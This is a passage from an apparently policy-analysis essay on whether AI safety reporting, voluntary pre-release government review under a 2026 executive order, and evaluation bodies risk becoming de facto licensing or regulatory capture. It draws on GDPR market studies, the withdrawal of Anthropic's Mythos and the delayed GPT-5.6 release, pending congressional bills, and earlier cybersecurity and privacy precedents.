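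Most of the effect had disappeared by the end of the year. The number of suppliers and the overall index were back at about their old levels, though advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated than before. Johnson and colleagues had no control group, because the law also changed how sites outside Europe behaved. They also made only one scan before it took effect, so they trust the first week's figures most. The recovery may mean the effect was temporary, but the sector had also been growing for years, and regulators fined nobody in it until the end of 2020. Stricter enforcement might have made the change last longer.

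The websites favoured Google without any regulator telling them to. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a site may expect a large supplier to offer a better product or carry less legal risk. A hospital choosing an AI model might think the same way if a government body had tested only the largest companies' models, even if the tests were voluntary and no law required hospitals to look at the results.

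A second study, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), found a larger and more lasting change. It followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, but they had only about 3.3% of total usage. The fall in new apps matters more. Entry dropped by 47.2%, and the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations dropped by 40%. Developers can't easily tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a burden that discourages weak ideas also discourages some good ones. Using an economic model, Janßen and colleagues estimated that the fall in entry would eventually reduce the value of apps to consumers by 32%, not counting any benefit from better privacy.

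Janßen and colleagues also had no control group. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1% of apps by EU developers disappeared, but so did between 37.7% and 50% of apps by developers in six other countries, including India and Japan. They conclude that the law affected developers almost everywhere, though some other worldwide cause could also explain these figures. But apps that asked for sensitive data were nearly twice as likely to leave within a quarter as apps that didn't. Entry to Apple's store also fell, which counts against a change in Google's own policies as the explanation. The study measures apps rather than companies, so it shows that fewer new apps arrived but gives little direct evidence on whether large companies gained.

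### How far does this carry over to reporting?

Janßen and colleagues assume that developers launch an app if they expect its revenue to exceed its costs. The GDPR raised costs through legal advice, data protection officers and paperwork, and it lowered revenue by restricting the use of personal data. A reporting duty only raises costs. In their October 2019 survey of 650 German app developers, 85% complained of administrative burdens and 48% of additional costs, while 38% of those who relied on advertising said their revenue had fallen. One in eleven had finished an app and then decided not to launch it. But nobody has separated the two effects in the entry figures, so we can't tell how much of the 47% fall the paperwork alone would have caused.

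The GDPR also applied to almost anyone with an app and a European user, while the reporting rule that Winter and Bullock defend would have applied to about five companies, none of them small. The privacy evidence therefore gives serious reason to worry about a reporting duty for everyone who builds products with AI, but little reason to worry about one for frontier developers only.

Even a narrow duty, if vaguely worded, could affect small companies more as the GDPR did. One developer in the survey had removed several small apps because the legal position was unclear and the risk didn't seem worth taking. If an AI law demanded "adequate" safety reports and punished inadequate ones with large fines, small companies would need expensive advice to find out whether they had complied.

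### Size thresholds and the accusation against Anthropic

Supporters of reporting duties usually answer the cost problem by exempting small companies. This became part of a public quarrel in October 2025, when David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Sacks also said the company was mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that was damaging start-ups. He was replying to a post by Anthropic's Jack Clark, who called the attack "perplexing" and said that the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

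A week later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied at greater length in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He pointed out that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, was written to exempt companies with yearly revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them were its customers.

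The exemption is a good answer to the charge about small companies, but the point about customers is weaker. Start-ups that build products on Anthropic's models are its customers, but start-ups that train competing models are its rivals, and a supplier does best with many customers and few rivals. Sacks offered no evidence of the strategy he described, and Wei and colleagues observe that accusations of capture in AI often serve the interests of the companies and investors who make them. A company's motive doesn't settle whether a rule favours it, since it can sincerely support a rule that entrenches it or cynically support one that is good for everyone.

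The quarrel resumed in August 2026, when Sacks, who had by then left the White House, compared a possible AI agency to America's motor vehicle offices and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Such queues would come from licensing, since a company that only has to file a report needn't wait for an answer. Amodei said that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow frontier companies down and give smaller competitors an advantage. Kahn, an editor at *Fortune*, accepted that large restaurant chains probably comply with regulation more easily than small ones, but noted that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. His example shows that competition can survive regulation, but it is weaker evidence about a market in which a new entrant has to spend heavily on computers before selling anything.

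One problem with thresholds is that they can discourage companies just below them from growing. Suppose, again for illustration, that a company has revenue of $490 million, earns 10 cents of profit on each extra dollar of revenue, and would face $5 million a year in compliance costs once it reached $500 million. It would have to grow beyond $540 million before the extra profit covered those costs. Until then it would do better to stay small, or to sell itself to a larger company that already has the necessary staff. These are the companies most likely to challenge the leaders. But the problem is probably minor at the frontier, where companies can grow very fast. By Amodei's account, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months, and no company growing like that would hold back to save $5 million. Legislators could also phase the duties in as revenue rises.

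Developers can evade thresholds based on computing power. Guha and colleagues mention a developer who trains several models below the limit and combines their outputs. They also point out that such thresholds miss small but powerful models.

Computing gets cheaper, so a fixed compute threshold will apply to more companies every few years even if the law stays the same. The newly covered companies will have to start from nothing, while the first ones will already have trained staff and tested procedures. An agency with the power to change the threshold could correct this by raising it, but could also lower it, as California's Frontier Model Division could have done for fine-tuned models. Companies will try to influence the decision either way. One European expert told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to raise the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act so that fewer models would count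 as advanced.

Even a well-placed threshold protects only the companies below it, so a rule can still favour one large company over another. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new spending while their competitors have to catch up. Anthropic had published a safety policy in 2023, so a law that required large developers to publish one would have cost it less than it would have cost a rival without one. Whether this is a harm depends on whether the policies are useful, because a law that requires useful policies removes the advantage of not having one.

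### Who influences the tests?

Exempting small companies does not stop large ones from influencing an evaluation body. Critics raised this problem in October 2024, when more than 60 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, signed a letter asking Congress to give the US testing centre a statutory basis. The letter came from the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group (ITI and ARI, 2024). The signatories asked for resources for research and for testing AI systems before release. They urged Congress to act before the end of the year so that the United States, rather than other countries, would shape technical standards.

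Paul Winfree called this "classic regulatory capture" in *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency*, in National Review. Winfree, who had directed budget policy at the White House's Domestic Policy Council under President Trump, argued that technology companies were choosing their own regulator and could use it to stifle competition. He also objected that Congress had neither created the centre nor funded it, and that one of its prominent staff members, Paul Christiano, had put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20%.

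Some of these objections conflict. Congress could have fixed the lack of authority by passing the law that the companies wanted, but Winfree told it to reject that law. An official who fears an AI takeover is also unlikely to serve the companies that build the most advanced systems. Winfree wrote that the companies wanted the centre "empowered to regulate their industry", but the letter mentions no such power. The signatories also included Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which distribute or develop AI models that anyone can download, as well as universities and the consumer group Public Knowledge. Such organisations would have little reason to help the largest companies exclude competitors.

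There is a better argument for Winfree's conclusion. *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute*, from the Center for AI Policy, noted that the institute had begun testing new models through agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Its staff would therefore gain most of their experience on those companies' systems. They might come to regard the ability to detect and ban dangerous users as a basic safeguard. A company that runs its model on its own computers could pass a test for this, but one that lets people download its model could not, however harmless the model was. The tests could favour the first kind of company without anyone intending it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes the more general problem that policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to the people who have it, who in AI mostly work for the dominant companies. It also argues that rapid innovation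 and concentrated resources make the industry especially prone to capture.

So far, researchers have found more evidence of influence towards weaker regulation. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 sets of experts on AI policy, none of whom worked for developers of general-purpose models at the time. Most feared that capture would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three interviews touched on the use of policy to affect competition, and most interviewees didn't think that US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured. One expert said that AI companies weren't trying to build regulatory barriers because their products weren't yet commercially successful. That reason no longer applies. Kahn cites a report that put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $65 billion in August 2026.

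*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identified 249 cases that matched known patterns of corporate influence in 100 news articles published around the negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. The most common involved the argument that regulation stifles innovation, or ways of avoiding existing law. News reports are an imperfect sample, because an open campaign against a law is easier to report than quiet advice on how to design a test. But Dean Ball, who is much more sceptical of regulators, reached a similar view in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wrote that technology companies had rarely lobbied in recent decades for rules to keep out competitors, though they had often used existing rules to their advantage.

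If this pattern continues, a captured evaluation body would probably be too lenient. This failure would differ from the one in the foothold objection, because lenient tests waste money and reduce the benefits u and V but don't restrict anyone. The largest companies would gain unfairly only if officials were lenient with them and strict with others, or if customers trusted a test that meant little. This risk is worth watching for because Wei and colleagues' interviewees described companies promoting their own measures of safety and steering debates into technical details where officials are at a disadvantage.

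### Could weak disclosure rules protect the industry?

Researchers at the AI Now Institute, which campaigns for stronger control of AI companies, have the opposite worry about reporting duties. In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) responded to an article by Amodei arguing for a national transparency standard. They opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws that Congress was then considering, but thought a weak federal law could be just as harmful, because it might require a few disclosures, forbid the states to ask for more, and make the industry look responsible while little changed.

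Brennan and colleagues cite facial recognition as a precedent. In 2019, as campaigners called for bans on its use in areas such as policing, several technology companies stopped opposing regulation and began to support mild versions of it. Washington State then passed a law with Microsoft's backing. Brennan and colleagues say it provided for optional audits and consultation, whereas many campaigners had wanted to ban police use altogether. The case shows that companies sometimes prefer a weak law to a strong one, but not that the legislature would have passed a ban if the weaker law had not been available.

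The earlier formula omits the harm they fear, because it counts only unwarranted restrictions. If a disclosure law prevents a justified restriction, that also counts against the law. Much of this harm would come from the clause that overrides state laws, and Congress could require disclosure without that clause. Amodei's October statement partly supports the suspicion that companies will ask for both, since he says that Anthropic prefers a uniform federal approach to a patchwork of state laws. But he also says that the company opposed the ten-year ban, which offered no federal alternative, and that it supported California's law because Congress was moving too slowly. The effect on the industry's reputation is harder to remove, because companies can cite their compliance with any law they are able to follow.

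Brennan and colleagues still regard disclosure as necessary and urgent, but want it alongside stronger measures, including bans on the worst uses of AI, compulsory testing before release, strict enforcement of competition law, and limits on how much data companies may collect and reuse. The limits on data may conflict with the enforcement of competition law. Limiting the use of personal data is a central principle of the GDPR, and Google and Facebook gained market share in the week after that law took effect.

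## Did the voluntary review order of June 2026 become licensing?

Events in Washington in 2026 provide a better test of Ball's prediction than California's Frontier Model Division, which never operated. On 2 June, President Trump issued an order that invited AI developers to show the government their most capable models before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. By the end of the month, the government had forced one company to withdraw two models and persuaded another to offer its newest model only to approved customers. Critics on the left and the right called this de facto licensing, meaning that developers in practice wait for government approval although no law requires it.

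### From Mythos to the order

In early April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Rinehart's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, says that until then companies could train, test and release models freely. On 5 May, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the department had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

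These agreements were voluntary, but reports the day before had said that the administration was considering pre-clearance of new models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that sources at leading AI companies spoke of cooperating with the White House, which the companies saw as necessary to avoid "more draconian steps". The companies were therefore under pressure to cooperate before the June order.

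Trump was due to sign a tougher order on 21 May but called off the ceremony, saying the order could weaken America's lead in AI. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* says the abandoned draft required a 90-day review before release. Jessica Melugin of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, said in its *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach* that earlier leaked drafts had also stopped short of mandatory licensing. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a government can require a company to submit a model for testing without having the power to block its release.

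### What the order allowed

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up two things. The first was a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA would use this process to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models".

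The second was a voluntary framework for developers. A company could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners" to receive it early. The law firm Latham & Watkins points out that the 30-day period comes before the release to these partners, not before the public launch. The public could therefore wait longer than 30 days.

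Under the disclaimer in section 3(c), nothing in section 3 may be "construed to authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This rule of interpretation prevents an official from citing the review framework as the legal basis for a licence, but it doesn't stop the government from restricting a model under another law. Section 5(a) preserves "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency", which includes any power over AI models that a department already had.

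Section 5(c) weakens the disclaimer further, because under it the order creates no right enforceable in court against the government. A company that believed officials were running a licensing system could challenge them under some other law, but it could not sue to enforce section 3(c).

Readers immediately disagreed about what would follow. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) thought the disclaimer reinforced the administration's commitment to a voluntary approach. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that the administration had little desire to regulate AI. But *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, noted that section 3 also laid the groundwork for a mandatory system, and CEI warned against turning voluntary collaboration into an unofficial system of AI governance.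 Dean Ball went further, arguing that the order actually established involuntary licensing.

### Two models withdrawn and one delayed

On 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreigners from using Mythos and a related model, Fable, which Anthropic had released to the public. Anthropic disputed the decision but took both models offline, according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. Anthropic probably cut off American users too because a company that sells access over the internet can't easily tell which of its users are foreign.

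OpenAI was then preparing to release GPT-5.6. According to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 24 June. The source said Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it. The White House's cybersecurity office and its science and technology office asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

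OpenAI agreed and started a limited preview on 26 June. It sent officials the names of proposed customers, and they gave feedback. Altman publicly called this "bad news" because the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, after 18 days. Rinehart quotes the terms Lutnick announced, under which Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models.

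OpenAI's restriction ended a week later. The US testing centre ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told reporters that the administration had given the company approval, and OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July. A White House official denied this. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

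### The secret framework and the public accord

The administration said on 3 August that it had finished the framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the next day it discussed the draft with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others, but had no plans to publish it. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, companies may submit closed models (those that outsiders cannot download), and the text states that it does not restrict open models after their release.

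Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about its "unpredictable approach" and cited the June export controls, according to another Fortune article (2026). The framework was still secret in mid-October, so Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who was allowed to read it.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies promised to maintain strong internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to assess them, and have a board committee at each company review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The sentence most relevant to the foothold objection, also quoted in Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have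 signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), suggests that it could eventually be sensible to make these voluntary steps compulsory by law.

The accord's White House task force adopted a charter in October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December, the task force's chairs and the companies set a deadline of 31 December for hiring auditors and dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as still "nonbinding".

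There may already be a compulsory element. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), a news summary that deserves caution, describes a requirement, dated 9 October, that AI companies report security incidents. It mentions no penalty for failing to do so.

The legal basis varied from one step to the next:

| Date in 2026 | Step | Legal power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May | Testing agreements | None over the companies, which agreed voluntarily |
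| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 | The President's authority to direct federal agencies; no duty on developers |
| 12 June | Withdrawal of Mythos and Fable | The Commerce Department's power over exports |
| 26 June | Limited release of GPT-5.6 | None; the White House made a request |
| 30 June | End of the controls, on terms that covered future models | The export power again |
| 9 July | Public release of GPT-5.6 | None; the White House denied that permission was needed |
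| August | Review framework | Section 3(b) of the order, for companies that choose to take part |
| 29 September | Accord | None; the companies made promises |

Only the export controls compelled a company to do anything.

### Was it licensing?

Adam Conner makes the fullest case that the order became licensing. He works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that published his *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that the steps together do, because the President now determines what standards a new model must meet, who may use it early and when the public may have it. OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic, so the export controls acted as a threat to every other developer.

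Conner is particularly worried about favouritism. The administration could secretly decide that the Republican National Committee was a "trusted partner" and the Democratic one was not, which would give one party better AI before an election. It could also hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own. Both examples are hypothetical, but he notes that the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over its work for the Defense Department.

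In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to be licensed. Rinehart reached a similar conclusion from the right. He argued that companies remain free on paper to release their models, but that this freedom increasingly depends on meeting secret standards that officials enforce at their discretion.

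The White House official is right about the law on the GPT-5.6 release. No statute or regulation required OpenAI to wait, and the company described its decision as voluntary. But the official overstated section 3(c) by saying that the order bars any mandatory licensing. Conner is also wrong to call the administration's actions a stark contradiction of the order. The Commerce Department did not use section 3 to restrict Mythos and Fable, so it did not breach section 3(c), which concerns only what section 3 authorises.

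Whether this counts as de facto licensing depends on what companies do, and the critics have the better evidence on that. OpenAI had finished its model and planned a launch, but it postponed the launch at the government's request, waited for government tests, and released the model after officials were satisfied. The public would have seen much the same sequence under a licensing statute.

One release is still weak evidence of a system. If a company declined the review, released a highly capable model and suffered no penalty, that would strongly support the White House's account. If the Commerce Department imposed controls on that model without finding a new danger, Conner's interpretation would be much stronger. The August framework cannot settle the question while it remains secret, because outsiders cannot see what officials expect of a company or how long they may take.

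### Did the order cause the restrictions?

The foothold objection requires that the voluntary process made the restriction more likely, not just that it came first. There is little sign that it did so for the export controls. On 12 June, the agencies had used only 10 of their 60 days to design the framework. The Commerce Department's power over exports is much older than the order, so the department could have restricted both models even if Trump had never signed it. Conner suggests that the administration was punishing companies for not complying with its requests, but there was no framework yet for Anthropic to refuse, so any request it turned down must have been informal.

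Ball wrote that the withdrawal of Fable helped prove his analysis of the order correct. The withdrawal supports his forecast that the government would control who could use frontier models, but not the claim that the order established this control.

The GPT-5.6 release is different because OpenAI itself linked it to the order. The company said it was releasing the model in phases, at the government's request, because the framework did not exist yet. It called this a "short-term step" and said it was helping the administration develop the framework and a repeatable process for later models. The White House's request also resembled section 3(b), in that the government would see the model early and trusted partners would get access next. The order had given officials and the company a procedure they could use before anyone had written its rules.

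OpenAI's explanation is not conclusive, because a company that gave in to a threat would have good reason to describe its choice as cooperation with a voluntary programme. But the source in Axios said that OpenAI had been working with the government on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, so fear of the same treatment cannot be the whole explanation. The source also said that the government had intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. Officials worried about those abilities might have asked for a delay even without an order.

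The most plausible account combines these causes. Mythos alarmed the government, the order suggested what a cautious release should look like, and the export controls made it risky to refuse. Lutnick's terms for Anthropic then directly connected the order and the export controls. The Commerce Department used an old compulsory power to obtain a promise of cooperation on future releases, which the new process was supposed to secure voluntarily. Critics such as Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton business school, quoted by Roytburg and Nolan, had already described this as repurposing existing authorities into a "backdoor licensing regime".

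The added risk of restriction from a voluntary review, h, therefore depends on powers held elsewhere in government. The same order would have been less dangerous in a country whose ministers could not stop a company from serving foreign customers. A disclaimer such as section 3(c) offers little protection because it limits only the new process, and the threat comes from older laws.

These events do not fit Ball's 2024 story of an idle AI office very well. They better fit his expectation that established agencies would do much of the work if serious risks appeared. In June 2026, an established department used an existing power to deal with an apparently serious risk, without needing a request from a teachers' union or medical association. That counts against blaming a new AI office.

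### What would a false alarm cost?

Restrictions that prevent more harm than they cause do not count towards h. The Next Web says AI can find 10,000 previously unknown software vulnerabilities in a month. If Mythos could do anything like that, a pause of a few weeks while defenders repaired their systems may have prevented more harm than it caused. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

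The case for delaying GPT-5.6 was weaker. OpenAI said the model had not reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's own safety policy. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, it found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce one that worked. A developer has an obvious interest in a reassuring result, and officials may have known something they could not publish. But because of this secrecy, outsiders cannot check whether the delay was justified.

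The no-regret test concerns a world where the danger never arrives, so the relevant case is a false alarm. Suppose, purely for illustration, that customers would gain $10 billion a year from a new model compared with the next best one. A delay of 13 days, the time between OpenAI's preview and its public launch, then costs

$10 billion × 13 / 365 = $356 million.

In the earlier example, the institution had a net benefit of $20 million before any foothold effect. Dividing this by $356 million gives a break-even h of about 5.6%. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a false alarm in the period, and having a review process makes officials 50 percentage points more likely to respond with a delay. The added risk is 10% × 50% = 5%, which costs about $18 million, so the review just passes the test.

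If the same false alarm delayed two such models, the cost would be about $36 million and the review would fail the no-regret test. These figures overstate the loss because they exclude the customers who had access during the preview, but they also leave out the chance that officials keep asking for more tests and lengthen the delay. A review process can therefore stop being a no-regret measure without ever banning a model, if short delays are likely enough and the models are valuable enough.

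### Did the process protect the largest companies?

The first companies to suffer were two of the industry's leaders, as one would expect when the government restricts models for being too capable. This counts against the incumbency branch of the foothold objection, as does the fact that the framework leaves companies free to build on open models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of competition from Chinese models.

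The way officials wrote the framework points in the other direction. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft and submitted edits in late July, according to Fortune. The White House said it was also consulting many other companies, and some smaller ones attended the August meeting. But Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI developers were unhappy with the secrecy. A company that helped write the rules has an advantage over competitors that have never read them, because it can design its next model to satisfy them without guessing.

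Early access may also have given certain customers an advantage, since businesses on the approved list could use GPT-5.6 for almost two weeks before their competitors. CEI had warned in June against arrangements that privilege selected firms. Early access has a good justification in cybersecurity, where it lets hospitals and banks repair their systems before criminals get the same tools. The justification is weaker for other uses. A large company with a Washington office is also more likely to get onto such a list than a new one.

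### What part did the testing centre play?

Voluntary review is separate from an evaluation body, and most of the evidence so far concerns voluntary review. The US testing centre did not impose the export controls, and the request to limit GPT-5.6 came from two White House offices. Executive Order 14409 put the NSA, not the centre, in charge of deciding which models were covered, and required only that the Commerce Department's standards institute be consulted.

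The centre's known contribution was to test GPT-5.6 before the public release. This may have shortened the restriction, since officials who wanted reassurance could get it from the centre. Nothing here suggests that the centre's staff wanted a wider role or lobbied for the delay. This does not settle whether a government with more testing capacity would have improvised less.

Testing probably had some effect on h. Lutnick reportedly wanted every relevant part of government to have tested *and approved* the model. Once a minister insists on this, a test meant to provide information becomes a condition of release, even if the testers have no authority or ambition to restrict anything. An evaluation body makes the condition easier to impose, because a minister would struggle to demand tests that nobody can perform. Ball expected the pressure to turn testing into approval to come partly from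 within the office, but in this case it came from above.

According to SmarterX, Ball's remedy was to stop regulating individual models and have independent auditors, certified by the government, check each developer against its own published safety policy. He did not conclude that government should know less about AI. The September accord also relies on outside auditors, though the companies hire them and no law requires it. Such audits would still need a public body to decide who is competent to perform them, and compulsory accreditation can come to resemble licensing, as Guha and colleagues warned.

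### Bills to make review compulsory

By December, members of Congress wanted to put the government's informal power into law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were already working in September on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three further proposals, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models.

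Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest towards licensing, as it would require developers of advanced models to get approval before every release. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. A news release carried by Targeted News Service dates the bill to 3 December. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. Its original version had a Republican co-sponsor, and a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office emphasised that this version covered only developers that spent substantially on AI research, to spare smaller ones unnecessary paperwork.

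The third proposal, a bipartisan discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, matters most for the argument about evaluation bodies. Government testers would work inside AI companies and examine models before the companies used them, even internally. The US testing centre could require a developer to limit how fast its models' capabilities grew and to keep people in control of its research. Hashim and colleagues think this would allow the centre to ban fully automated AI research. The centre, which now tests models by agreement, would then have the power to restrict them, as the foothold objection predicts.

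None of these proposals is law, and their existence doesn't show that the review order led to them. Mythos, the later cases of AI agents hacking into other systems, and public anger about AI would each have given legislators a reason to act. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts also differ from the order in relying on independent organisations to verify safety, rather than on classified tests overseen by the NSA. If Congress were simply extending the system the order created, the bills would probably reuse more of it. Only the SAFE AI Act would give wide new powers to an existing evaluation body.

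The order may also have contributed by making informal control look worse than a statute. The Center for American Progress published Conner's attack on de facto licensing together with a demand that Congress legislate. He would let a president restrict an AI model temporarily, but only with disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Someone who opposes all licensing would see this as a slippery slope, because a voluntary process has ended in calls for a compulsory one. But if presidents will restrict alarming models with whatever powers they have, a law with published standards and a right of appeal could lower R, the harm from an unwarranted restriction, even if it made formal restrictions more common.

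## What became of comparable bodies and voluntary rules in other fields?

The review order of June 2026 is only months old, but voluntary rules and advisory bodies in other fields have had decades to become binding, stall or disappear. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026), a Federation of American Scientists article, compares the order with two earlier American initiatives, one of which became binding on some of those it addressed while the other never became law.

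### A cybersecurity standard that bound the government

In 2013, after a run of large data breaches, President Obama ordered the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards body, to write a Cybersecurity Framework. The first version, published in 2014, gave companies that run critical infrastructure a common vocabulary and a method for managing risks. Nobody had to use it, and a law passed later that year gave NIST a continuing role but kept the standards explicitly voluntary.

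The Framework then became compulsory for federal agencies in small steps. Every agency already had a chief information officer responsible for security and an inspector general who audited it each year. In 2016, the White House budget office and the Department of Homeland Security rearranged the audit questions to follow the Framework. This change needed no new law, money or staff, and auditors were grading agencies in the Framework's terms a year before agencies had to use it. In 2017, President Trump ordered in Executive Order 13800 that "each agency head shall use" the Framework and report on the agency's risks within 90 days. According to Liu, an agency that did badly risked cuts to its technology budget.

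Trump's homeland security adviser, Tom Bossert, said departments would now "practice what we preach", the trade publication MeriTalk reported. Liu's account contains no sign that NIST's staff pushed for the change; the pressure came from above, as it did with the testing of GPT-5.6.

For most private companies, the Framework is still voluntary after twelve years, though Liu says that procurement rules required government contractors to follow it. Ohio, Utah and several other states also give a company a defence against lawsuits over a data breach if its security follows a recognised standard such as the Framework. These laws don't require companies to follow a standard, but a company that ignores it can lose a case that a competitor would win. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Incentives or Obligations?* describes state legislatures giving similar weight to voluntary AI standards, including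 one from NIST, which now affect findings of negligence and the size of damages. People who had no part in writing a voluntary document can therefore give it legal force.

The rules did harden, but little of that counts towards h, the added risk of unwarranted restriction. The 2017 order set rules for how the government managed its own computers. Contractors had to do more paperwork, but that is a compliance cost and counts towards c.

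### Privacy principles that never became law

In 2012, the Obama administration published a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, which set out seven rights over personal data. Companies were to respect them through voluntary codes of conduct. Obama said he would work with Congress to "put them into law", and in 2015 his administration drafted a bill that the Federal Trade Commission could enforce. Industry called the draft an excessive obstacle to innovation, while consumer groups said it was full of loopholes and would override stronger state laws. No member of Congress introduced it.

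Liu attributes the difference to leverage. The government could make its own agencies and suppliers adopt the Cybersecurity Framework, but it wasn't Facebook's customer and didn't pay for Google's computers. The administration therefore needed a statute, but Congress was divided over privacy.

This explains why the President could not act alone, but not why Congress refused. Both industry and consumer groups disliked the draft, so it might have failed no matter what the government bought. The case is also better evidence about voluntary rules than about institutions, since the Bill of Rights created no new agency whose staff could keep pressing for a law. Companies were still regulated after it failed, and Liu mentions Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act among the state laws that have filled the gap left by Congress.

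### What Liu wants, and what Liu expects

Liu openly argues that voluntary AI rules should lead to binding law, and says the June order is "a good place to start, but it is a poor place to stop". Liu wants policymakers to plan the transition from the beginning and to use federal purchasing to bring it about, because AI companies want government contracts and the prestige that comes with them. Some legislators also want binding rules. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), Senator Warner's Secure AI Development Act would replace the order's voluntary access with a mandatory NSA review, backed by penalties.

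For someone who holds the foothold objection, this is better evidence of intentions than the papers by Anderljung, Bengio and their colleagues, which made licensing depend on danger. Liu's reasons, public trust and enforceable accountability, would apply even if AI never became more dangerous than it is now, which is the case the no-regret test considers. A binding law could be passed for those reasons even in that case.

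But Liu says that hardening "doesn't happen naturally" and offers the privacy case as a warning to people who assume otherwise. In that case, a president announced the same intention in 2012 and could not carry it out. Supporters of the objection can therefore claim that some people who back voluntary rules want them to harden, but they still need to show how often this happens.

### Drug regulation from labels to proof

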